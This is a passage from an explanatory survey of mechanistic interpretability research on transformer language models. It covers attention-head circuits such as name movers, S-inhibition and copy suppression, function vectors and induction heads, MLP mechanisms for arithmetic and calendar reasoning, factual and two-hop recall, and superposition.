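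The name movers' keys and values at "Mary" probably contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes before any name has been repeated. To find what steers the name movers' attention, Wang and colleagues therefore patched paths into their queries, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 with a large effect. Without these heads' normal contribution, the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from the last position to the second "John".

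The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run. Exchanging "Mary" and the first "John", for instance, inverts the position but leaves the repeated name as it was. The logit differences were:

| Name in the signal | Position correct | Position inverted |
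|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit a sum of two effects,

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

where $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the inverted one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct, an unrelated or the inverted name. The position thus matters more than twice as much as the name. It seems to be a relative position, because a longer opening that kept the distance between the two "John"s left the logit difference almost unchanged.

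The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they must get its position elsewhere. Wang and colleagues patched paths into these heads' values and found four earlier heads, all active at the second "John". Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", and two are induction heads, which attend to "went". When the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the positions differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. With different names in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The four heads therefore supply the position, while the S-inhibition heads may pick up the name from the second "John". The induction heads' keys depend on two previous-token heads.

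The whole route, from the earliest heads to the latest, is as follows:

| Group | Heads | Attention | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" → first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0 | second "John" → first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9 | second "John" → "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
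| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" → second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" → "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" → "Mary" | lowers "Mary" |

The full circuit of 26 heads also includes three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads, and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. Replacing everything outside the circuit except the MLPs with averages still left the logit difference at 87% of the full model's.

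If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, as this account holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%), so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

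Wang and colleagues don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they left the MLPs largely unexamined. The model can still do the task when any single MLP except the first is removed, but it fails when all the later ones are removed together. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer attended to neither name.

### What decoded tokens and attention patterns miss

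Decoding each head's output at the end of the prompt would reveal the name movers, because they write "Mary" in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. The negative name movers are easy to overlook because they push "Mary" to the bottom of the ranking, so a list of top tokens may show nothing related to the task. Direct logit attribution, however, gives them large negative scores.

The S-inhibition heads mainly write a name's position, and no word in the vocabulary means "the name nine tokens back". Their weaker signal about the name itself might decode to "John", which would suggest that they make this wrong answer more likely, when they make it less likely.

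The duplicate-token and induction heads are harder still to find, because they write at the second "John" and not at the last position. Decoding them at their own position might mislead us, since an induction head normally promotes the word it attends to. We might decode "went" and conclude that the head predicts the next verb, when later heads use its output as a pointer. The induction heads use the output of the previous-token heads in their keys, so that output need not resemble any row of the unembedding matrix.

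Attention patterns reveal some of these groups, but they don't explain them either. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers have debated since at least 2019 whether attention is enough to explain a model. In this circuit, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but one group raises that name's score and the other lowers it. Only their OV circuits distinguish them. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the information they read from it is the position of the first "John", which earlier heads have stored there. A pattern also can't show why a head attends where it does, and a large attention weight may matter little if the OV circuit turns the attended vector into a small one.

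### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a trained model would contain a head that lowers the correct answer. It studies L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text instead of a single task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In the task with Mary and John, the head suppresses the name movers' prediction in the same way, even though that prediction is correct.

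Two tests on the weights support this account. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token would change the scores of all tokens. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were about to predict that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's key matched best for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query came from the token's embedding, so the head doesn't merely attend to repeated words.

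These tests use idealised inputs, and a head might do something else in practice. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict, and only the part that lowered the token's own score. They compared this restricted head with one whose direct effect they replaced by an average:

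$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. The restricted head retained 76.9% of the effect overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

This is stronger evidence about one head than the name task provides, because it covers general text and tests both circuits. But the explanation doesn't specify how strongly the head will act in a given context, and about a quarter of the head's effect remains unexplained.

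### Heads that specify the task

Some heads carry information about the task itself, rather than a word or a position. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for these heads using prompts that show a task through example pairs, such as words and their opposites. They averaged each head's output at the end of many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average output as the model processed these altered prompts. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer.

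In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest average scores over many tasks. The sum of their average outputs for a given task is its function vector. Adding this vector to the stream about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task on a bare word, without any examples. These are the average accuracies on six tasks:

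| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector loses most of its effect when added in late layers, so it seems to trigger computation in later components. In a task with several subtasks, a head can therefore be essential because it specifies a step, even if it does none of the computation for that step.

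Decoding gives an incomplete picture of these vectors. The one for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals to plural nouns, but the one for translation into French decodes to meaningless fragments. Todd and colleagues also built new vectors that matched the originals' scores for their top 100 tokens. For opposites, the new vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. A vector that matched the scores of all 50,000 tokens reached 39.6%. Much of what the list of top tokens leaves out therefore affects the scores of the other tokens.

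Vectors for some tasks can be built by combining the vectors for others. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, the model gave the right capital in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the full task. For French translation, the same method worked in only 6% of cases. Selecting an item and transforming it can therefore have separable representations, but not for every transformation.

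### Function vector heads and induction heads

Function vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the example pairs, much as induction heads would. They are also an alternative to induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in this ability, even in large models. The paper defines induction heads by their copying behaviour, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs.

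In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head put on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. To score function vector heads, they used Todd and colleagues' patching test. They then took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, because in most models function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector measure.

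This relation can distort the results of an ablation. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt accuracy on tasks with ten examples, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

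Earlier work had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters. Both kinds of head therefore have a role, and which one "drives in-context learning" depends on how the term is defined.

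Training history may explain why induction and function vector scores are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, but they haven't tested whether function vector heads would still form without induction heads during training.

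*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using 16 to 80 heads chosen separately for each task. The vectors that worked came mostly from the colon just before an answer. In Gemma 3, the vectors failed to make the model perform a task without examples, so Todd and colleagues' result may not hold for every model family. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a way to choose the heads without patching each one. It ranks them by how far their output on a task's prompts departs from their average output over a large body of text. A large departure alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer, so the resulting vectors still need to be tested by intervention.

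### Reading a head's function from its weights

All these studies start from a set of prompts, so they can miss what a head does on other inputs. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by working from the OV table of every head, without running the model. For a relation such as country to capital, they collect pairs like France and Paris and look up the tokens the head would promote most when attending to "France". The head's score is the share of pairs for which the right token is near the top, usually among the first 10, or the first 25 in Llama 3.1 with its larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing a relation if its score exceeds 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

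Elhelo and Geva scored the heads of six models, up to Llama 3.1 70B, on 20 relations. To check the scores against the heads' behaviour, they gave the models sentences such as "This is a document about England" and decoded each head's output at the last word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures correlated at 0.85 for capitals. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole sentence. They conclude that some heads perform different operations in different contexts.

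They also set the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 of them in most models. These results are for one of the models:

| Relation | Full model | Without its heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the heads for capitals barely changed accuracy on other tasks (from 89% to 90%). Removing those for comparative adjectives lowered it from 92% to 63%, so those heads must also contribute to other tasks. The ablations support the scores for a group of heads, but don't show that each head in the group contributes.

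The result for capitals is also relevant to the task of turning "France" into "paris". A head whose OV circuit maps countries to their capitals can attend to "France" and write "Paris" directly at the end of the prompt, so an MLP doesn't have to retrieve the capital first.

The method can also work without a list of relations. Elhelo and Geva found the tokens on which each head acts most strongly and had GPT-4o describe the pattern in the tokens the head promotes in response. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". But the tables cover only the OV circuit, so they can't show when a head attends to "France". They also cover only relations between single tokens, so they would probably miss S-inhibition heads, whose input is a position that other heads have added to the residual stream.

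### Heads for the steps of written reasoning

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that handle separate subtasks of chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They gave Llama-2 7B problems about fictional ontologies, which are invented categories linked by rules such as "every dax is a blick". Solving one involves finding the relevant rule, moving from one category to the next and writing the conclusion.

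The heads that move information along the links between categories appear in the first half of the layers, and those that write the answer token appear in the second half. This resembles the order in GPT-2, where heads that detect the repeated name come before those that write the other name. However, this account doesn't specify which query, key or value each group of heads feeds.

Dutta and colleagues also found several pathways working in parallel, some drawing the answer from the original question and others from the steps the model had already written. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the model as working through both the written procedure and a direct shortcut, which converge in later layers. A written step may therefore be only one source of a correct answer. To find out how much the answer depends on that step, a researcher would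 have to block the heads that read it and leave intact those that read the question.

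## How can the computation of an MLP be explained?

If we hold a head's attention weights fixed, its output depends linearly on the residual stream, so two matrix products describe what the head does. An MLP can't be summarized this way because every neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Researchers therefore study neurons one at a time or in groups, and have made the most progress on arithmetic.

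The experiments on sums of three numbers did not explain how the model computes the sum. Heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B carry the numbers to the last position, and the sum becomes readable there around layer 24. Researchers largely agree that MLPs do the addition in between, but not on how.

### Analysing a neuron

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One of its examples, neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, shows how to analyse a neuron.

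We can start with the inputs that activate the neuron. Every prompt "a − b =" is a point on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other, so we can run the model on many pairs and plot the neuron's activation at each point. This neuron is highly active when the result is between 150 and 180, so its high activations form a diagonal band across the grid.

Decoding the neuron's output vector shows which tokens it promotes, in this case the numbers from 150 to 180. The neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer on each prompt is the answer's score there multiplied by the neuron's activation. The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158, so the neuron is active and promotes the correct token, along with thirty wrong ones.

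The map shows when the neuron is active but not what in the stream activates it. For that we need its reading vector $k_i$. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs $c_j$, the neuron's input is a sum too (leaving out normalisation and constants):

$$k_i \cdot x = k_i \cdot h_0 + \sum_j k_i \cdot c_j$$

If a head that delivers 226 adds 5 to this sum and a head that delivers 68 subtracts 2, the neuron receives 3 from them. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, so the researcher has to do this twice.

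Finally, ablation tests whether the model relies on the neuron as the map suggests. Removing the neuron should hurt performance on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 more than on other prompts. Removing a single neuron usually has too little effect to measure clearly, so researchers remove groups of neurons with similar maps.

### Late MLPs at the last position

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to locate the arithmetic computation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They ran the model on pairs of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" with different numbers, and copied the output of one MLP or attention block at one position from one run into the other. The blocks with large effects were the first MLP at the positions of the numbers, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 at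 the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

This experiment doesn't distinguish a block that carries the numbers from one that carries their sum, because the numbers and the sum both differ between the two questions. So Stolfo and colleagues repeated it with pairs of questions that have the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the attention blocks had much the same profile across layers, with a peak at layer 13. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, and the peak MLP effect moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14–18. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last position, where MLPs around layer 20 write the sum.

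GPT-J correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions with three numbers, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Pythia 2.8B until it answered about 40% correctly. The late MLPs at the last position had a large effect only after this training.

Nikankin and colleagues found the same layout in Llama-3-8B. A circuit with a few heads and most of the MLPs had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. Linear probes could extract the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 on. That is about eight layers before the logit lens can read the sum, so the model may first store the sum in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

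Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar division of labour by decoding in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*. They applied the logit lens after every attention block and every MLP of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". The first number was the top prediction after at least one attention block in 49% of prompts, and the second number in 45%. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. The correct sum emerged from layer 26 onward for results below 100, and around layers 35 to 40 for a set with results up to 520.

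In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers ever ranked first. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function that takes one number as an explicit argument and holds the other in an implicit form, which the layers gradually turn into the result. But the lens may miss a number because it lies in directions that match no token, so this finding doesn't show that the model treats the two numbers differently.

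Baeumel and colleagues' interventions also show that the operator can affect the answer many layers before it can be reliably decoded. In the large additions, the plus sign decodes reliably only at layer 37, but replacing the attention output in layer 14 with the one from a subtraction prompt lowers the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. They did not analyse neurons, and they regard a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

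### Many neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the late MLPs contain a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each apply a narrow rule. They measured each neuron's effect by patching and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce correct answers when the rest are set to their average activations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation.

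Some of these neurons respond to both numbers and promote possible results, like the one for 150 to 180. Others respond to only one of the numbers, for example when it is even, and often write information for later layers instead of promoting results. Together, neurons can single out a result that none of them singles out alone. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 165, and a third promotes results that end in 8. If each adds 1 to the scores of its numbers, 158 gets 3 and every other number gets at most 2.

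To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a list of rules based on the neurons' activation maps. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that fit the rule met a threshold of 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons, and a long enough list of rules will match most patterns.

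The ablations are better evidence. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95% to an average of 66%, and on average it lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also took individual prompts and removed neurons from all the rules that applied to each. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they tested, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. They therefore found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

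The damage also seems fairly specific to arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier ablations greatly harmed arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to test whether the model fails because too few of its rules cover a prompt. More neurons matched the prompts that the model got wrong, but together those neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. This was either because some neurons stayed inactive when their rule applied or because their output vectors promoted the right number only weakly.

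### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first study how GPT-J represents numbers. They ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 359 and looked for periodic patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 10 is the same for 3, 13 and 23, so it depends only on the last digit. A pattern with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. For numbers below 100, the residual stream also has a component that grows roughly in proportion to the number.

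They combined these patterns, and one with period 100, into a formula for the stream at the position of a number $a$:

$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 100\}$$

The matrix $C$ is fitted to the data. With a single period, the points form a helix, because as $a$ increases they go round a circle and also advance along a line.

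On a circle, adding is the same as rotating. With a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The number 7 lies at 252° and the number 8 at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small models trained on modular addition. 15 and 115 have the same positions on all four circles, since 100 is a multiple of every period, so the model also needs the line or some other information.

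To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a prompt with the wrong first number, then patched in either the actual stream for the right number or an approximation of it with nine terms. The table gives the resulting rise in the correct answer's score at the best layer. The principal components are the directions in which the stream varies most.

| Task | Actual stream | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
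|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of the information the model uses for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For the last three tasks, the principal components work better than the helix, so the model's number representation contains more than the helix.

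Heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into scores for number tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark support this sequence with path patching. MLPs 14 to 18 affect the answer mainly through later components, while MLPs 19 to 27 have a larger direct effect.

GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems when about 1% of its neurons were left intact and the activations of the others were replaced with their averages. The inputs to the intact neurons vary periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with fitted combinations of such periodic functions kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

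This leaves out the addition itself. To get from the circles for $a$ and $b$ to the circle for $a+b$, the model could use the identity

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

But this requires multiplying values, and a neuron in GPT-J applies its nonlinear function to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Many neurons together can approximate a product, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to Llama's gated MLPs.

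### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features instead of neurons. According to the paper, when the model adds two numbers, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. A blog review of the paper describes a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and that promotes results ending in 5. For 46 + 29, an estimate in the seventies and a last digit of 5 would leave only 75.

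*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also separates size from finer detail, but finds that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the sum, while attention mainly handles properties such as whether it is odd or even. This seems to conflict with results from GPT-J, where MLPs build nearly all of the helix for the sum, including its short periods. Training may explain the difference, since Nikankin and colleagues note that the paper's findings come from models fine-tuned on arithmetic.

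### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

A helix describes how the stream represents numbers, while a rule describes when a neuron is active. The same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron applies a rectifier to the input $\cos\big(2\pi(a+b-5)/10\big) - 0.9$. The input is positive only when $a+b$ ends in 5, so the activation map shows diagonal stripes ten apart. A researcher could record this as a rule about last digits or as a neuron that reads a circle with period 10.

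Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied plain addition and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained a method to find a small subspace of the stream that holds a chosen quantity, such as the starting month. Replacing only that part of the stream with its counterpart from another prompt should change the answer predictably. At the last position, it did so in over 95% of cases just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, replacing the starting month's subspace worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the answer's subspace began to work. So this MLP combines the two inputs.

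They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the answer's subspace. Only 28 qualified for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the questions about hours, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. Its other reading vector responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11. The gated MLP multiplies the two responses, giving the kind of product that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow in the plane of the period-5 circle, and together the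 arrows point to the position of the sum. However, only about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers this cleanly between their reading vectors, and none do so for plain addition, where both reading vectors respond to both numbers.

Removing only the two neurons with period 2 shifts the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This is consistent with long periods giving the answer's approximate size and short periods making it more precise, similar to the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

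Layer 18 also lies between layers 16 and 24, where the Llama models must do their addition. At layer 18 the sum is represented as positions on circles, which would explain why it only becomes readable with the logit lens several layers later.

These results largely reconcile the accounts, but some differences remain. A neuron that reads only a circle with period 100 should repeat its activity every hundred numbers. If it is active for results from 150 to 180, it should also be active from 250 to 280. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe has a single band, so it must read more than that circle. Feucht and colleagues did see the repetition when they copied the answer's subspace from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model became more likely to answer 14, but also 114.

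Nikankin and colleagues also argue that the model combines unordered rules instead of using an algorithm. We can't tell whether they are right from how the neurons combine, because every MLP adds up its neurons' outputs. It depends on whether one formula predicts when all the important neurons are active, including on numbers that the researchers didn't use to fit it. The 28 neurons come close to meeting this test for layer 18, although Feucht and colleagues think they missed some with longer periods. No comparable formula covers the thousands of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified in later layers and for other operations.

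Some of the disagreement comes from how the word "algorithm" is used. Baeumel and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues' work as evidence for structured algorithms, while the blog review describes the same findings as learned heuristics. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites Nikankin and colleagues together with Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that general models represent numbers on several circles, but Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

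No single explanation may fit all models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number representations are universal, but that models trained from scratch on single-token addition can learn several strategies, depending on the optimiser. All the neuron studies here use models that encode each number up to at least 300 as a single token. Models that split numbers into digits must also carry between tokens.

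### From 14 to February

The questions about months contain two subtasks, adding the numbers and converting the sum back into a month. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February, rather than counting six steps round a circle of months. The model represents months in a circle at the position of the month's name, but Feucht and colleagues found no such circle at the last position in layer 18.

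Feucht and colleagues used patching experiments to separate the addition from the conversion. They took prompts that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied the answer's subspace into an addition prompt. In 63% of these interventions, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so the addition had worked and the mistake came from the conversion, which they have not yet explained.

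They also trained linear probes for the circles on plain addition and used them to rotate the stream in prompts about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted as expected, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. Other information in the stream, or other components, must therefore support the original sum.

### Why facts are harder than sums

Researchers have also located factual recall in MLPs, but have explained much less of it. In 2023, Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how information flows through a model when it completes a factual statement. According to a later description of this work in *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025), MLPs first add features of a person or thing at the position of its name, and attention layers then process those features. Later in 2023, in *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced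 a lookup of facts to early MLPs, but they could not explain neuron by neuron how the lookup works.

A neuron's role in addition is easier to explain than its role in recalling facts. A grid of number pairs puts similar inputs next to each other, so a neuron's activity forms bands or stripes, and we can use a short rule to predict its activity on untested pairs. Facts can't be arranged this way, because nothing about the name "Mozart" implies that his mother was called Maria. We could list every tested name that activates a neuron, but we couldn't use the list to predict whether an untested one would. If the model also spreads each fact over many neurons that are used for other facts, even a complete list for one neuron explains little.

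### Following neurons through two-hop questions

Yu and colleagues trace how neurons contribute to recalling facts, without trying to find a rule for each neuron. Their method, logit flow, also treats the internal coordinates of attention heads as neurons. Each coordinate's reading vector is a row of the value matrix, and its output vector is a column of the output matrix.

For neurons in later layers, logit flow measures how much adding a neuron's output $c$ to the layer's input $h$ raises the log-probability of the predicted token $s$:

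$$\text{importance}(c) = \log p(s \mid h + c) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Both probabilities come from the logit lens. Early MLP neurons often don't promote the answer themselves, so Yu and colleagues score them by what they activate. They take the 300 most important attention neurons, with reading vectors $w_j$, and calculate

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{300} \text{importance}_j\,(w_j \cdot c)$$

An early neuron scores highly if its output strongly activates attention neurons that promote the answer. Adding up the scores for each layer and position gives a map of where the prediction comes from. But the score is a dot product, which measures only a possible route and leaves out how later layers change the signal, so the map needs interventions to support it.

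Yu and colleagues applied this to 889 questions such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama-2-7B and distinguished four stages. At the person's name, MLP neurons add features of that person, and attention neurons extract attributes from these features. At the relation ("mother") and the last position, deeper MLP neurons add more information, and then attention and MLP neurons extract the answer.

The relation has to come in at the later positions because the model can't use later words when it processes earlier ones. Its stream at "Mozart's" is therefore identical whether the next word is "mother" or "father". Yu and colleagues confirmed that the scores at the name don't separate "Maria" from "Leopold". The difference starts to grow only at the relation and the last position.

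A two-hop question such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" needs two facts in sequence, first that Mozart's mother is Maria and then that Maria's spouse is Leopold. On 568 such questions about three people, the model answered 52.3% correctly. In 42.4% it named the intermediate person (Maria in this example), and in the remaining 5.3% it named the first person's own spouse (Constanze).

When the model wrongly answered "Maria", the position of "mother" had more influence than when the model answered correctly. Yu and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. The features of a person come mainly from layers 7 to 20, and the facts that combine a person with a relation come mainly from layers 20 to 31. The upper layers at "mother" therefore contain "Maria". If attention copies this information to the last position at layer 28, only a few layers remain to look up her spouse. Those layers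 raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more. Activation patching and an analysis of two newer Llama models gave similar results.

If this is right, giving Maria's features to the early layers should help. Yu and colleagues added a mechanism called back attention, which lets an early layer read the upper layers' results from a previous pass through the model. After they trained back attention at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%. Some of the gain may come from the training itself, because the comparison is with the original model. They also tried back attention at different layers of an older Llama model on sums of three numbers. Accuracy peaked at 93.2% at layer 6 and declined steadily at higher layers, where fewer layers remain to use the information.

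## What if no single head or neuron carries the subtask?

Neurons that do arithmetic are unusually easy to describe. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

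Four neurons are enough to show how this can work. They form six pairs, and we can let each of six features activate one pair. (A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property.) Say that "Texas" activates neurons 1 and 2, each at a strength of 1. A later neuron can detect Texas by computing

$$\max(0,\; n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

This is 1 when Texas is active. Each of the other five features activates at most one of the two neurons, so the result is 0 when only one of them is active. But if the features with the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 are active together, all four neurons are on and the result is 1 even without Texas. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

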